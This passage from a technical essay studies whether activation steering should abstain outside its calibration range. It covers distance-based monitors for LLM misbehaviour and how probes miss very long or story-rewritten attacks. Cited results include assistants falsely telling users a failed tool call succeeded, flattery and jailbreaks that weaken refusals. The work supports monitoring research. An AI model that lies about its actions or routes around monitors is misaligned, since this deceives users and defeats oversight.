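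The Williams plot shows leverage on the horizontal axis and the standardised residual (the gap between measured and predicted response, in units of its expected spread) on the vertical axis, with a vertical line at the warning leverage. Points to the right of the line with small residuals are unusual cases that the formula still predicts well. Cases to the left with large residuals look ordinary but are predicted badly, perhaps because they work by another mechanism. Points that are both unusual and badly predicted are the clearest sign that the formula is being used outside its domain.

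The beam data show why leverage and residual size both matter. Beam 4 has high leverage but an ordinary residual. Beam 1 has a leverage of 0.418, which is below both warning values, but its residual is more than three times the expected size. Removing either beam and refitting shifts the coefficients noticeably.

When a steering system decides whether to act, only the horizontal value on a Williams plot is available, which is the activation's distance from the calibration data. The vertical value depends on what the correction does to that activation, which nobody has measured yet. Developers could measure the vertical values later by steering a sample of unusual activations and scoring the resulting text. The completed plot would be good evidence on whether a correction works outside its calibration range.

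### Five hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions

Each Llama 2 7B activation has 4,096 numbers, so p is 4,097 with an intercept. With 500 examples, XᵀX is a 4,097 × 4,097 matrix of rank at most 500, so it has no inverse and the leverage formula can't be used. The warning value, 3p/n, is 24.6, but no fitting example can have a leverage above 1. A developer would need more than 12,291 examples to get the warning value below 1.

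Statistical software handles the second problem by capping the threshold. According to Minitab's *Methods and formulas for diagnostic measures in Fit Regression Model*, the program flags leverages above 3p/n or 0.99, whichever is smaller. The cap doesn't help with activations. When a regression has more weights than examples, it can generally fit every example exactly, so every example has a leverage of 1 and the program would flag them all.

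Researchers handle the missing inverse in different ways when computing distances for activations. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) adds a small constant to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) ignores correlations and divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation. This always works, but it would give (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same score. *TrajGuard* (2026) first reduces the activations to their principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. *PCA leverage* (2015) used the same reduction to find faulty images in brain scans.

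Suppose a developer keeps 20 principal components of the 500 examples. With the intercept, p is 21 and the leverage warning value is 63/500, or 0.126, which corresponds to a D² of about 62. The developer could instead choose a cut-off that includes 95% of familiar data, as Vogels and colleagues do for their target range. If the data are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, whose 95th percentile is about 31. An activation with a D² of 40 is therefore out of range under the percentile rule but well within range under the leverage rule.

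| Rule | Cut-off for D² with 20 components and 500 examples | Activation with D² = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of Gaussian data | 31 | outside |
| 2p/n | 41 | just inside |
| largest value among the fitting examples | low forties, if the data are Gaussian | usually inside |
| 3p/n | 62 | inside |

The 3p/n leverage rule gets laxer as dimensions are added. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, D² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so its spread shrinks relative to its mean as d grows. The rule's cutoff is a D² of about 3d + 2, which excludes 2.5% of familiar cases in one dimension and fewer than one in 10,000 in 20 dimensions. In 50 dimensions, the cutoff would be about 152, compared with 67.5 for the percentile rule.

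Neither cut-off marks a point where predictions become unreliable. By the variance formula, the prediction error's standard deviation is only 4% larger at a D² of 40 than it would be with perfectly known weights, and 6% larger at 62. The percentile rule is the better default for a range check because it fixes how often the system will flag familiar activations as unfamiliar. This holds only if the developer sets the cut-off from held-out examples rather than the chi-squared table, since real activations may not be Gaussian.

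### Minimum and maximum on each coordinate

Rodríguez and colleagues avoid covariance by using the range from the lowest to the highest source value on each coordinate. This range has a different problem in high dimensions. If a new value on one coordinate comes from the same distribution as n old ones, all n + 1 values are equally likely to be the largest, and likewise the smallest. So the new value falls outside the old range with probability 2/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution.

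With 500 calibration examples, an ordinary activation has about a 0.4% chance of being out of range on any given coordinate. In a model whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, it will be out of range on about nine of them on average. This average doesn't depend on how the coordinates are correlated. If they were independent, only one ordinary activation in 10,000 would be within range on every coordinate. The developer would need about 92,000 examples to bring the average down to one out-of-range coordinate in every 20 activations.

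A rule that abstained whenever any coordinate was out of range would abstain nearly always. It is more sensible to decide separately for each coordinate, since nine out-of-range coordinates out of 2,304 affect little of the correction. A developer who wants a single decision for the whole activation could count the out-of-range coordinates and compare that count with the counts for held-out ordinary text. Because coordinates are correlated, the out-of-range ones are likely to cluster, so the count for ordinary text will vary more than it would if coordinates were independent.

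### Whether every prediction is an extrapolation

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) make a more sweeping version of this argument in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They call a prediction an interpolation only if the new point lies in the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull as d grows, unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. At 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

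Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained image classifier's internal representations, kept a random selection of coordinates, and checked how many test images fell within the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 coordinates, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. With only 500 examples, even 20 components would presumably leave most ordinary activations outside. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models are almost always extrapolating and that, since these models perform very well, extrapolation is no sign of poor performance.

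*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that test points fall outside the convex hull of the training data in high dimensions, and attributed this to volume concentrating near the boundary. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of a ball's volume lies in the outer 5% of its radius. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that test images fall outside the hull, even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but describes the extrapolation as limited.

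Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies more directly in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objecting to the space in which Balestriero and colleagues draw the hull. If the data lie on a curve, a point midway along the curve is outside the straight line joining its ends, although nobody would call it an extrapolation. Bonnasse-Gahot took small image classifiers whose last hidden layer has 128 units and trained a second network to compress that layer's activity. Compressing it to eight numbers, and sometimes four, preserved the classifier's accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull. Closeness to the training examples also predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

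Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make points outside a hull appear to lie inside it. Every corner of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but this was no longer apparent when the team compressed such cubes to two dimensions with eight popular methods. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy test partly answers this concern by showing that the compression kept the information needed to classify ordinary test images, but it doesn't show that the compression would also keep the features that set unfamiliar images apart.

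For steering, the more important weakness is the inference that extrapolation is harmless because models do well when they extrapolate. The test images came from the same sources as the training images and fell outside the hull only because high-dimensional hulls are nearly empty, so the good results were on familiar kinds of data. An answer in Swahili is a different kind of data from an English calibration set. The argument therefore doesn't justify trusting a correction on unfamiliar inputs.

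*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that some smooth functions of very many variables can be extrapolated stably, within limits that depend on how unequally the variables matter. In one dimension, accuracy can improve exponentially fast with more data on familiar cases, but it improves much more slowly under stable extrapolation. In infinitely many dimensions, accuracy improves slowly even on familiar cases, so extrapolation slows it relatively little. To use such a guarantee, developers would need to know that the function belongs to the right class, and they don't know that about the effect of steering on text.

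### What the discarded components can hide

Keeping 20 components makes D² computable, but an activation can match the calibration mean on all 20 and still be extremely unusual in the other 4,076 directions. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 5 along one retained component and 0.1 along a discarded one. A shift of 1 unit is a fifth of a standard deviation along the retained component and ten standard deviations along the discarded one. The shift along the discarded component would add 100 to a D² computed over all directions, but it adds nothing to a D² computed over only the 20 retained components.

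*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* measures how an activation changes from one layer to the next and reports that the most informative anomalies are in the dimensions that barely vary for clean inputs. It divides each coordinate's change by that coordinate's spread to amplify these anomalies. Principal components are chosen for high variance, so they would tend to discard these dimensions first and may miss the anomalies.

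Adding a constant to every variance has a similar but weaker effect. With a constant of 1, the variance along the low-variance direction rises from 0.01 to 1.01, and the ten-standard-deviation shift adds about 1 to D² instead of 100. A smaller constant restores the sensitivity, but with 500 examples most of the low-variance directions have no measured variance, so the constant determines how unusual a shift along them looks.

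A partial remedy is to measure both D² within the 20 components and the length of the part of the activation outside them. The developer can set a percentile cut-off for each using held-out text. This would catch an activation that lies unusually far outside the components' subspace, but it could still miss a small shift in a direction in which activations normally vary little, because the length combines thousands of directions.

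### Averages over tokens and single tokens

Many developers average activations over all the tokens of a text before fitting anything. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for unsafe prompts, averages the token vectors from a model's second-to-last layer, then computes one mean for safe prompts and another for unsafe prompts. It averages a new prompt's vectors in the same way before measuring the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer mean, so the comparison is consistent. Using two means also avoids drawing one boundary around both groups and the gap between them.

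Steering, however, usually changes one token's activation at a time, and a range fitted on averages is too narrow for single tokens. If the tokens in a text were independent, an average over K of them would have a standard deviation √K times smaller than a single token's, so D² for a single token would be K times too large. With K = 25 and 20 components, an ordinary token would have a D² of about 500 against a cut-off of 31, so the range check would reject almost every token.

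Neighbouring tokens are correlated, which makes the mismatch smaller. If every pair of tokens had a correlation of 0.2, averaging over 100 tokens would divide the standard deviation by 2.2 instead of 10. An ordinary token's D² would still average about 96, three times the cut-off.

Averaging new inputs too would remove the mismatch, but it can hide the problem the check is supposed to find. *AP-OOD* (2026) constructs a case in which familiar and unfamiliar sequences have the same average, so no distance computed from averages can distinguish them. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which monitors robot-control models, got better results by computing the distance separately for each token position and taking the largest.

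If one ordinary token in 200 exceeds a D² of 40, a 500-token conversation will contain an average of 2.5 such tokens. A developer who scores each conversation by its largest distance and wants few false alarms therefore has to set a new cut-off, using the largest distance from each ordinary conversation. For token-by-token steering, the calibration set should consist of single tokens from the positions where the system will intervene.

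### How distance scores perform on language models

The most extensive test comes from Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models (classifiers that label conversations safe or unsafe) on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, such as jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. They fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations on safe conversations, then added a weighted Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian to the guard model's score. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would trigger it.

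| Test set | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The figures give the share of bad conversations that the monitor caught. Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, because they also count a test set of familiar misbehaviour. Adding distance helped on every set, but the monitor still missed most of the unfamiliar misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues found that distance helped more, in relative terms, where activations lay far from the line along which familiar safe and unsafe conversations varied. The flattering answers lay near that line. If the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text never mattered in a network's training, the network can map both onto the same familiar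 activations, and no distance measure on those activations will then detect that the text is unfamiliar.

Harmless but unfamiliar text was a bigger problem. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, while the combined monitor flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian cut this to 7.6% without reducing the share of misbehaviour caught.

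The leverage formula may explain why 20 examples were enough. If 20 fitting examples all lie in the same new direction, they share at most one unit of leverage along it, so each has at most 1/20. With at most 85,000 examples in the fit, that direction can add no more than about 4,300 to D² for a similar conversation. Feng and colleagues give 50 to 100 as typical values of D, or 2,500 to 10,000 for D², so the Swahili direction no longer dominated. A developer can therefore fix a known gap with a few examples, but harmful text added by mistake would lower D for similar harmful text just as effectively.

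Distance can even rank cases the wrong way round. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) summarised how activations change across a small model's layers in nine numbers and fitted a Mahalanobis-type distance to normal text. The distance ranked a random hateful message above a random normal one only 44.4% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the same nine numbers did so 64.4% of the time, so the numbers did help distinguish hateful messages from normal ones, but the distance combined them badly.

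This happens because a group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre plus the variance around that centre. Suppose normal text has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on some coordinate, and hateful text has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The average squared distance from 0 is 1 for normal text and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for hateful text. The hateful group is off-centre but varies less, so most of its members look more typical than normal text does. Saghir found the same reversal for toxic comments and irony, but not for jailbreaks or spam, where distance ranked the groups correctly. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, unwanted examples typically vary less than wanted ones when steering suppresses a behaviour, so a range fitted on wanted text can produce this reversal unless the two groups are far apart.

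Saghir also found that a related distance score, when used to detect spam, mostly measured message length. It ranked spam above normal messages 91.9% of the time, but only 53.0% of the time when the messages compared were of similar length.

Image classifiers offer a more favourable setting because their training data come in many labelled classes. The standard method measures the distance to the nearest class mean and sets a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) improved on this by also using how much the distances to the different classes vary, since a familiar image tends to be close to one class and far from all the others. On two of three standard benchmarks, it performed best of the methods tested. A steering calibration set usually has only two groups, source and target, so this variation carries much less information than it does with a thousand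 classes.

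## Whether harmful behaviour lies outside the range

Distance measures how unfamiliar an activation is, but a developer mostly cares whether it is harmful. If harm usually came with unfamiliar activations, the choice between acting and abstaining would come up constantly, and a range check could also help detect harm. One reason to expect this is that harmful behaviour lies "in the tail", though that phrase can mean three different things.

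### Three meanings of "tail"

- A behaviour can be rare, appearing in perhaps one answer in 10,000.
- An activation can be extreme along one harm-related direction, such as the Assistant Axis.
- An activation can be unlike the calibration data in any direction, whether or not that direction has anything to do with harm.

A range check measures only how much an activation differs from the calibration data. In the earlier one-coordinate example, an activation of 10 was both extreme and out of range, but with thousands of coordinates an activation often has only one of these properties.

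| Case | Rare behaviour? | Extreme along a harm-related direction? | Unlike the calibration data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B plays a ghost on request | no | yes, ghosts are among its least assistant-like characters | no, ghost was one of the 275 characters that Lu and colleagues used |
| A model tells a harmless joke in Swahili, with an English calibration set | no, for Swahili speakers | no, the guard model that Feng and colleagues trained flagged no Swahili conversations | yes |
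| A model gives dangerous instructions in reply to a request it refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 | yes | not necessarily | not necessarily |

A model can, rarely, produce harmful answers to familiar kinds of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and examine what changes when there are far more requests in deployment than in testing. For each request they estimate the probability, p, that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas. Many requests that a model nearly always refuses have a small but nonzero p. If each of 500,000 requests had a p of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500,000, or 99.3%.

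Jones and colleagues also forecast how bad the worst request will be. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory implies that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ is roughly a straight line in ψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. So the worst requests in a large deployment can continue a pattern that a small test already shows. But they did not measure activations, so the requests with the highest p could still be unfamiliar. They also leave out users who adapt their requests to the model.

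Sampling creates a further problem for a range check. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a refusal in one run and instructions for chlorine gas in another. The randomness only enters when the model picks the first token of its answer. The activation at the last token of the request is therefore the same in both runs, and no check on it can separate them. A check on later tokens might, because by then the texts differ.

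### Drift along the Assistant Axis

The best data on extreme positions along a single direction come from Lu and colleagues. They had three frontier models play users in conversations with each of their three target models. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems that people might take to a therapist, and the nature of AI. For each turn, they averaged the target model's activations over its response and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis.

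In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the usual range for an assistant. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, their projections fell much further. This happened with every target model and every simulated user, and none of the simulated users attempted a jailbreak.

The fall seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written. A regression on the content of the latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's projection onto the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the projection had moved since the previous response. Projections stayed high after requests for a checklist or a technical explanation. They were low after users demanded to know what the model experiences, asked for writing in a particular voice, or confided something painful. Most such messages are harmless, so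 a low projection often means only that the model is responding to an unusual but legitimate request.

Fifteen turns may also be too few to show that models don't drift while coding. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding-agent sessions, reports drift across 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The drift appeared mainly in the models' self-presentation and tone, and its practical consequences varied with how the models were used.

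To test whether drift leads to harm, Lu and colleagues paired 275 role prompts with 10 innocuous questions, which gave 2,750 first turns at many positions on the axis. They then followed every first turn with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, and had a language model judge the answers. The further a first turn lay from the Assistant end, the larger the share of harmful answers that followed, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model.

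The "angel" and "demon" roles lay at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. First turns that were near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

### What a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 supports

A linear fit on position along the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm rates between first turns (the square of the correlation). Most of the variation therefore comes from something else, such as which character the model is playing. If position and harm rate were both normally distributed, the tenth of first turns furthest from the Assistant end would contain between a quarter and a third of the most harmful tenth, compared with a tenth for a random selection of the same size.

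The correlation is probably weaker in ordinary use. Lu and colleagues chose roles that cover the whole axis, and a correlation usually shrinks when the cases are less spread out. Each harm rate also averages 440 answers, which removes most of the noise, so the correlation between a projection and a single answer would be lower.

The result is still useful as an early warning, because the projection came from a turn before the harmful question. It is better evidence that activations near the Assistant end are safe than that activations far from it are dangerous. A developer could reasonably look more closely at a conversation with a low projection, but would be wrong to treat every low projection as harmful. The correlation alone also doesn't show that position causes harm. The steering experiments are better evidence of that, because pushing activations towards the Assistant end made persona-based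 jailbreaks succeed much less often.

These harmful answers also followed mostly familiar first turns. The role prompts covered the same characters that Lu and colleagues used to build the axis and set their activation capping threshold. They set it at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 responses, so at least a quarter of the calibration responses lie beyond it. An activation can therefore be far past the threshold and still be well within the calibration range. So the experiment that most clearly links position to harm only weakly supports the idea that harm lies outside the range.

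An axis that separates harmful from harmless personas may help more than measuring distance from the Assistant. An angel and a demon could be equally far from the Assistant but fall on opposite sides of such an axis. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built axes for deception and sycophancy from contrasting prompts for harmful and harmless personas. The first principal component of the resulting vectors cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones. Across ten evaluation datasets, probes that used projections onto such components generalised better than probes trained on raw activations.

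### Direct tests of distance

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, make the strongest case that harmful text differs from ordinary text. They argue that an adversarial prompt must depart from ordinary language to exploit a model, so a filter only has to learn what safe text looks like. In one test, they fitted a distribution to 10,000 harmless texts and measured how far 2,000 toxic texts lay from it. Their full filter uses nearest neighbours instead. On a benchmark of offensive posts, it could catch 95% of the posts while flagging 2.0% of safe prompts. The best competing filter had to flag 75.2% of safe prompts to catch as many.

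But the safe texts were instructions written for AI assistants, and the harmful ones came from separate collections, including social media posts, so a filter could do very well just by telling posts from instructions. The distances also come from separate models that summarise whole texts, not from the activations of the model a developer wants to steer.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, controlled for more of this. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a name from Alice's group, and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned a name from Bob's group. They fitted their detectors to activations from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. An earlier version of the task had used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could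 succeed just by noticing that "Alice" was missing. Adding names improved detection on only one dataset and often made it much worse.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that fail without an obvious sign. Their agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B, served simulated customers of an airline or a shop. A run counted as a success only if the database ended up in the right state, which happened in 64 of the 660 runs. For each step, they measured how far the activation just before the agent acted lay from the mean of successful runs, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. A run's score was its largest distance at any step.

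| Test | Bad cases | How often a bad case was further away than a good one (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguly and colleagues | toxic texts | 94.4% |
| Johnston and colleagues, Mistral 7B | prompts that trigger the faulty rule | 81.6% |
| Johnston and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | prompts that trigger the faulty rule | 74.1% |
| Naagarajan and Streif | failed agent runs | 78.7% |
| Naagarajan and Streif | failed runs without any tool error | 62.4% |

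Distance carries information about bad behaviour in all of these tests, but the averages hide large differences between tasks. For Johnston and colleagues' Llama model, detectors averaged about 90% or more on arithmetic. On questions about city populations and text sentiment, they averaged 49.4% and 52.8%, no better than guessing, even though the model had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names.

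Distance also seems to have detected that the model was in an unusual mode, whether or not that mode produced a mistake. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so Johnston and colleagues could compare prompts where the two rules agreed with prompts where they disagreed. In the Llama model, distance picked out the Bob-like prompts 75.0% of the time when the rules agreed and 71.2% when they disagreed. Mistral showed the same pattern.

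In the agent experiment, part of the signal was the length of the run. The number of steps alone ranked failures above successes 71.6% of the time. Distance did so 78.7% of the time, but this fell to 67.9% once Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of transcript length. Most of the failures also weren't harmful in any strong sense. Only 11.1% of them involved an action that put the customer's goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent stopped too early or handed the customer to a human.

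One comparison, on a smaller set of runs, is more favourable to distance. Distance ranked failures above successes 90.2% of the time when the agent had made a wrong change, such as altering an order with invented details, and 76.3% of the time when the agent had given up. The successful runs were scored against a reference that included them, which inflates both figures, but the difference suggests that wrong actions may be easier to detect than omissions.

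### Harm from ordinary-looking activations

Some harmful answers look normal in almost every respect. In one of Feng and colleagues' test conversations, a user asks for a gym playlist, the function that creates playlists returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. The request, the function call and the wording of the reply are all routine, and the only thing wrong is that the reply contradicts the error. The test set has 1,458 conversations in which the assistant lies about a failed or missing function. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the guard model caught 0.6% of them. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised this to 2.7%, only slightly better than the 1% that random flagging would catch.

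Failed agent runs also consist largely of ordinary activations. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to the successful ones that defined "normal", until failures made up 30% of the reference. The detector's ranking score hardly changed, from 84.2% to 84.9%. They explain that an agent about to give up behaves normally until it stops, so most steps in a failed run look like steps in a successful one. A range check would find nothing unusual in those steps, even if it caught the one where the run went wrong.

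### Harmless inputs that look unusual

The Swahili conversations from the previous section are the clearest case of harmless text far from the calibration data, since the monitor using Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. Feng and colleagues also measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, using a model trained on safe conversations. With perplexity, the monitor flagged only 10.9% of the Swahili conversations and caught almost as much of the unfamiliar misbehaviour, 36.3% on average compared with 38.1% for distance. Many of the false alarms therefore came from the choice of measure and could be avoided with little loss in detection.

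Ganguly and colleagues report consistent performance in more than 14 languages from a filter trained only on English, which seems to contradict the Swahili result. However, the harmful examples in their benchmarks come from each dataset and the safe ones from their own corpus. A filter that flagged everything not in English would also score well on harmful text in other languages. Testing for false alarms requires harmless text in those languages, which Feng and colleagues used.

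Changes that seem harmless can also shift the baseline. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model as the simulated customer, the success of a detector that measured distance between texts fell from 80.5% to 54.7%. Their activation-based detector changed little, from 78.1% to 81.0%. This favours measuring distance on activations, at least at the point where an agent chooses its next action.

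### How much harm a range check could catch

A check with no information about harm would flag harmful and harmless cases at the same rate, so the share of harmful cases a check catches means little without its false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, Naagarajan and Streif's activation distance caught 55.6% of failed runs. They set the threshold for that rate using only 21 successful runs, so 10% is about two runs. Combining distance with text and tool errors raised the share caught to 63.2%. If 5% of runs failed in deployment, a quarter of the combined detector's alarms would be for failed runs, and if 1% failed, 6% would be.

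Serious harm is likely to be much rarer than that. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a range check flags 1% of the harmless ones. Even if it caught half of the harmful conversations, only 50 of the roughly 10,050 it flagged would be harmful. About 99.5% of flagged conversations would be harmless, so being out of range could not by itself justify a correction. The case for intervening would have to come mainly from the harm check.

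The closest estimate at a low false-alarm rate comes from Feng and colleagues. When their monitor also used distance, it caught about a tenth of the misbehaviour that the guard model had missed. The gain was much larger for jailbreaks than for lies about failed functions, so the average depends on the choice of test sets. The figure also measures what distance adds to a guard model, so it doesn't show how much a range check would catch alone.

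The share of real-world harm that lies outside a given intervention's calibration range is unknown. These studies all use bad behaviour that researchers selected or induced, and most measure distance from a general set of safe text or successful runs, not from the few hundred examples used to build a steering vector. On present evidence, a range check with a 1% false-alarm rate probably would not catch most harm. To measure the share, a developer would need to take a random sample of deployment conversations, label each for harm and measure its distance, much as Amberg and colleagues cross-tabulated mutagens by whether they were in or out of domain. If harm is as rare as in the example above, 10,000 conversations would contain about one harmful case, so the sample would have to be very large.

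## How well fitted interventions work outside the range

The case for abstaining depends on corrections being least reliable on activations unlike those they were calibrated on. A correction that fails by doing nothing is no worse than abstaining, but one that spoils a good answer or weakens another safeguard is worse.

### When the wanted behaviour does not appear

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* that steering stopped working on a different kind of question. They built vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from multiple-choice questions about traits such as agreeableness and power-seeking, comparing the activations at the two answer letters. On held-out questions from the same collection, moderate steering moved the answers in the intended direction. They then wrote 540 questions of the kind users might ask, covering nine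 traits, and had Llama 3 70B rate the steered answers for the trait and for coherence. Steering made no obvious difference at any strength.

Hao and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar activations, but they did not measure how unfamiliar the activations were. The question format also changed: the vectors came from the token where the model picks a letter, while the new questions called for prose. The measure changed too, from a count of matching letters to a judge's rating. Format can't be the whole explanation, because steering also made no obvious difference on the half of the new questions that offered two explicit options and asked for the final answer first.

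A poor calibration set can also produce a weak vector, even when the new input is familiar. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built refusal vectors from seven datasets, using 256 examples from each, and tested them on the same five benchmarks. Their score is the average share of prompts on which at least one tested strength switched the model from refusing to complying, or the reverse. On the model Tülu-3-8B, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 depending on the dataset.

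Bodin and colleagues argue that examples from a model's own training data make the best vectors. The highest score came from a training dataset, but an outside dataset scored 0.977 and beat the other two training datasets. The three highest-scoring datasets were also the top three on a Llama model that is not known to have trained on any of the seven. Some datasets seem to make better vectors whether or not the model was trained on them. A vector's failure on new inputs is therefore weak evidence about the effect of distance from the calibration range, unless that vector is known to work well on familiar inputs.

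### Damage to other safeguards

A correction can keep its intended effect on new data and still do damage there. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied steering that reduces over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They used five methods to fit corrections on 256 examples and applied the corrections to four models. The examples included proper refusals of harmful requests, to make the corrections less likely to weaken such refusals.

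The table gives their results for difference-of-means steering. Compliance is the share of harmless requests the model answered on a benchmark not used for fitting. Safety is one minus the average harmfulness score that a separate classifier gave the answers. The last column uses harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals.

| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak added |
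|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.35 → 0.54 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

A developer who checked only the first two columns of results would probably have approved most of these interventions. A method that makes its steering direction perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusal also had jailbreak losses, of between 0.09 and 0.25.

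These interventions make a model more compliant, so weaker resistance to jailbreaks is closely related to their intended effect. A correction towards honesty or refusal might not have this effect. However, Goyal and Daumé also found side effects under shifted conditions when they steered models to reduce hallucinations, so the problem isn't limited to refusal.

The text of the jailbreak prompts was unlike the examples used to fit the intervention, but their activations did not look extreme. Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen's activations on their first two principal components, and harmful requests with a jailbreak lay markedly closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A range check on those two components would probably have passed the jailbreak prompts, though their activations could still be unusual in the thousands of directions the plot leaves out.

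Steering can also reduce general ability. Hao and colleagues measured scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while steering models towards unrelated traits. Vectors built from a single pair of examples cut the score by 30.7% in the 8B model and 60.0% in the 70B model. With 89 pairs, the smaller model's score rose by 3.7% and the larger model's fell by 8.4%. The 70B model's text stayed coherent at higher steering strengths, so Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage better, but these MMLU results suggest the opposite.

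*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a simple model of such damage, in which the later layers handle an activation less reliably the further steering moves it from the region where activations normally lie. The damage in this model depends on where the activation ends up, so a correction could help an activation that starts outside that region by making it more ordinary, as a shift from 10 to 6 does in the earlier numerical example. This benefit assumes that the shift points back towards ordinary activations in the full space, not just along one coordinate.

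### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

A system that corrects only flagged activations also depends on its harm check. Kramár and colleagues tested many probes, including the linear probe described earlier. Results from the others show why it missed nearly every attack in very long prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on very long harmless prompts |
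|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 0.0% |
| Attention with rolling windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 3.33% | 1.17% |

The linear probe averages its score over every token. The long prompts are mostly computer code, with a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. If 100 tokens of such a prompt scored 10 and the rest scored −1, the average would be −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still missed most long attacks. The rolling version computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

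The rolling probe was trained only on short prompts but caught nearly all the long attacks, so the activations at individual tokens must still have carried a usable signal. The other probes failed mostly because of how they combined their scores. Training on long prompts also fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much.

Keeping the highest score can cause false alarms. One probe that did so missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts. The rolling probe missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, so better ways of combining scores don't prevent errors under every kind of shift.

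### One honesty direction in four new settings

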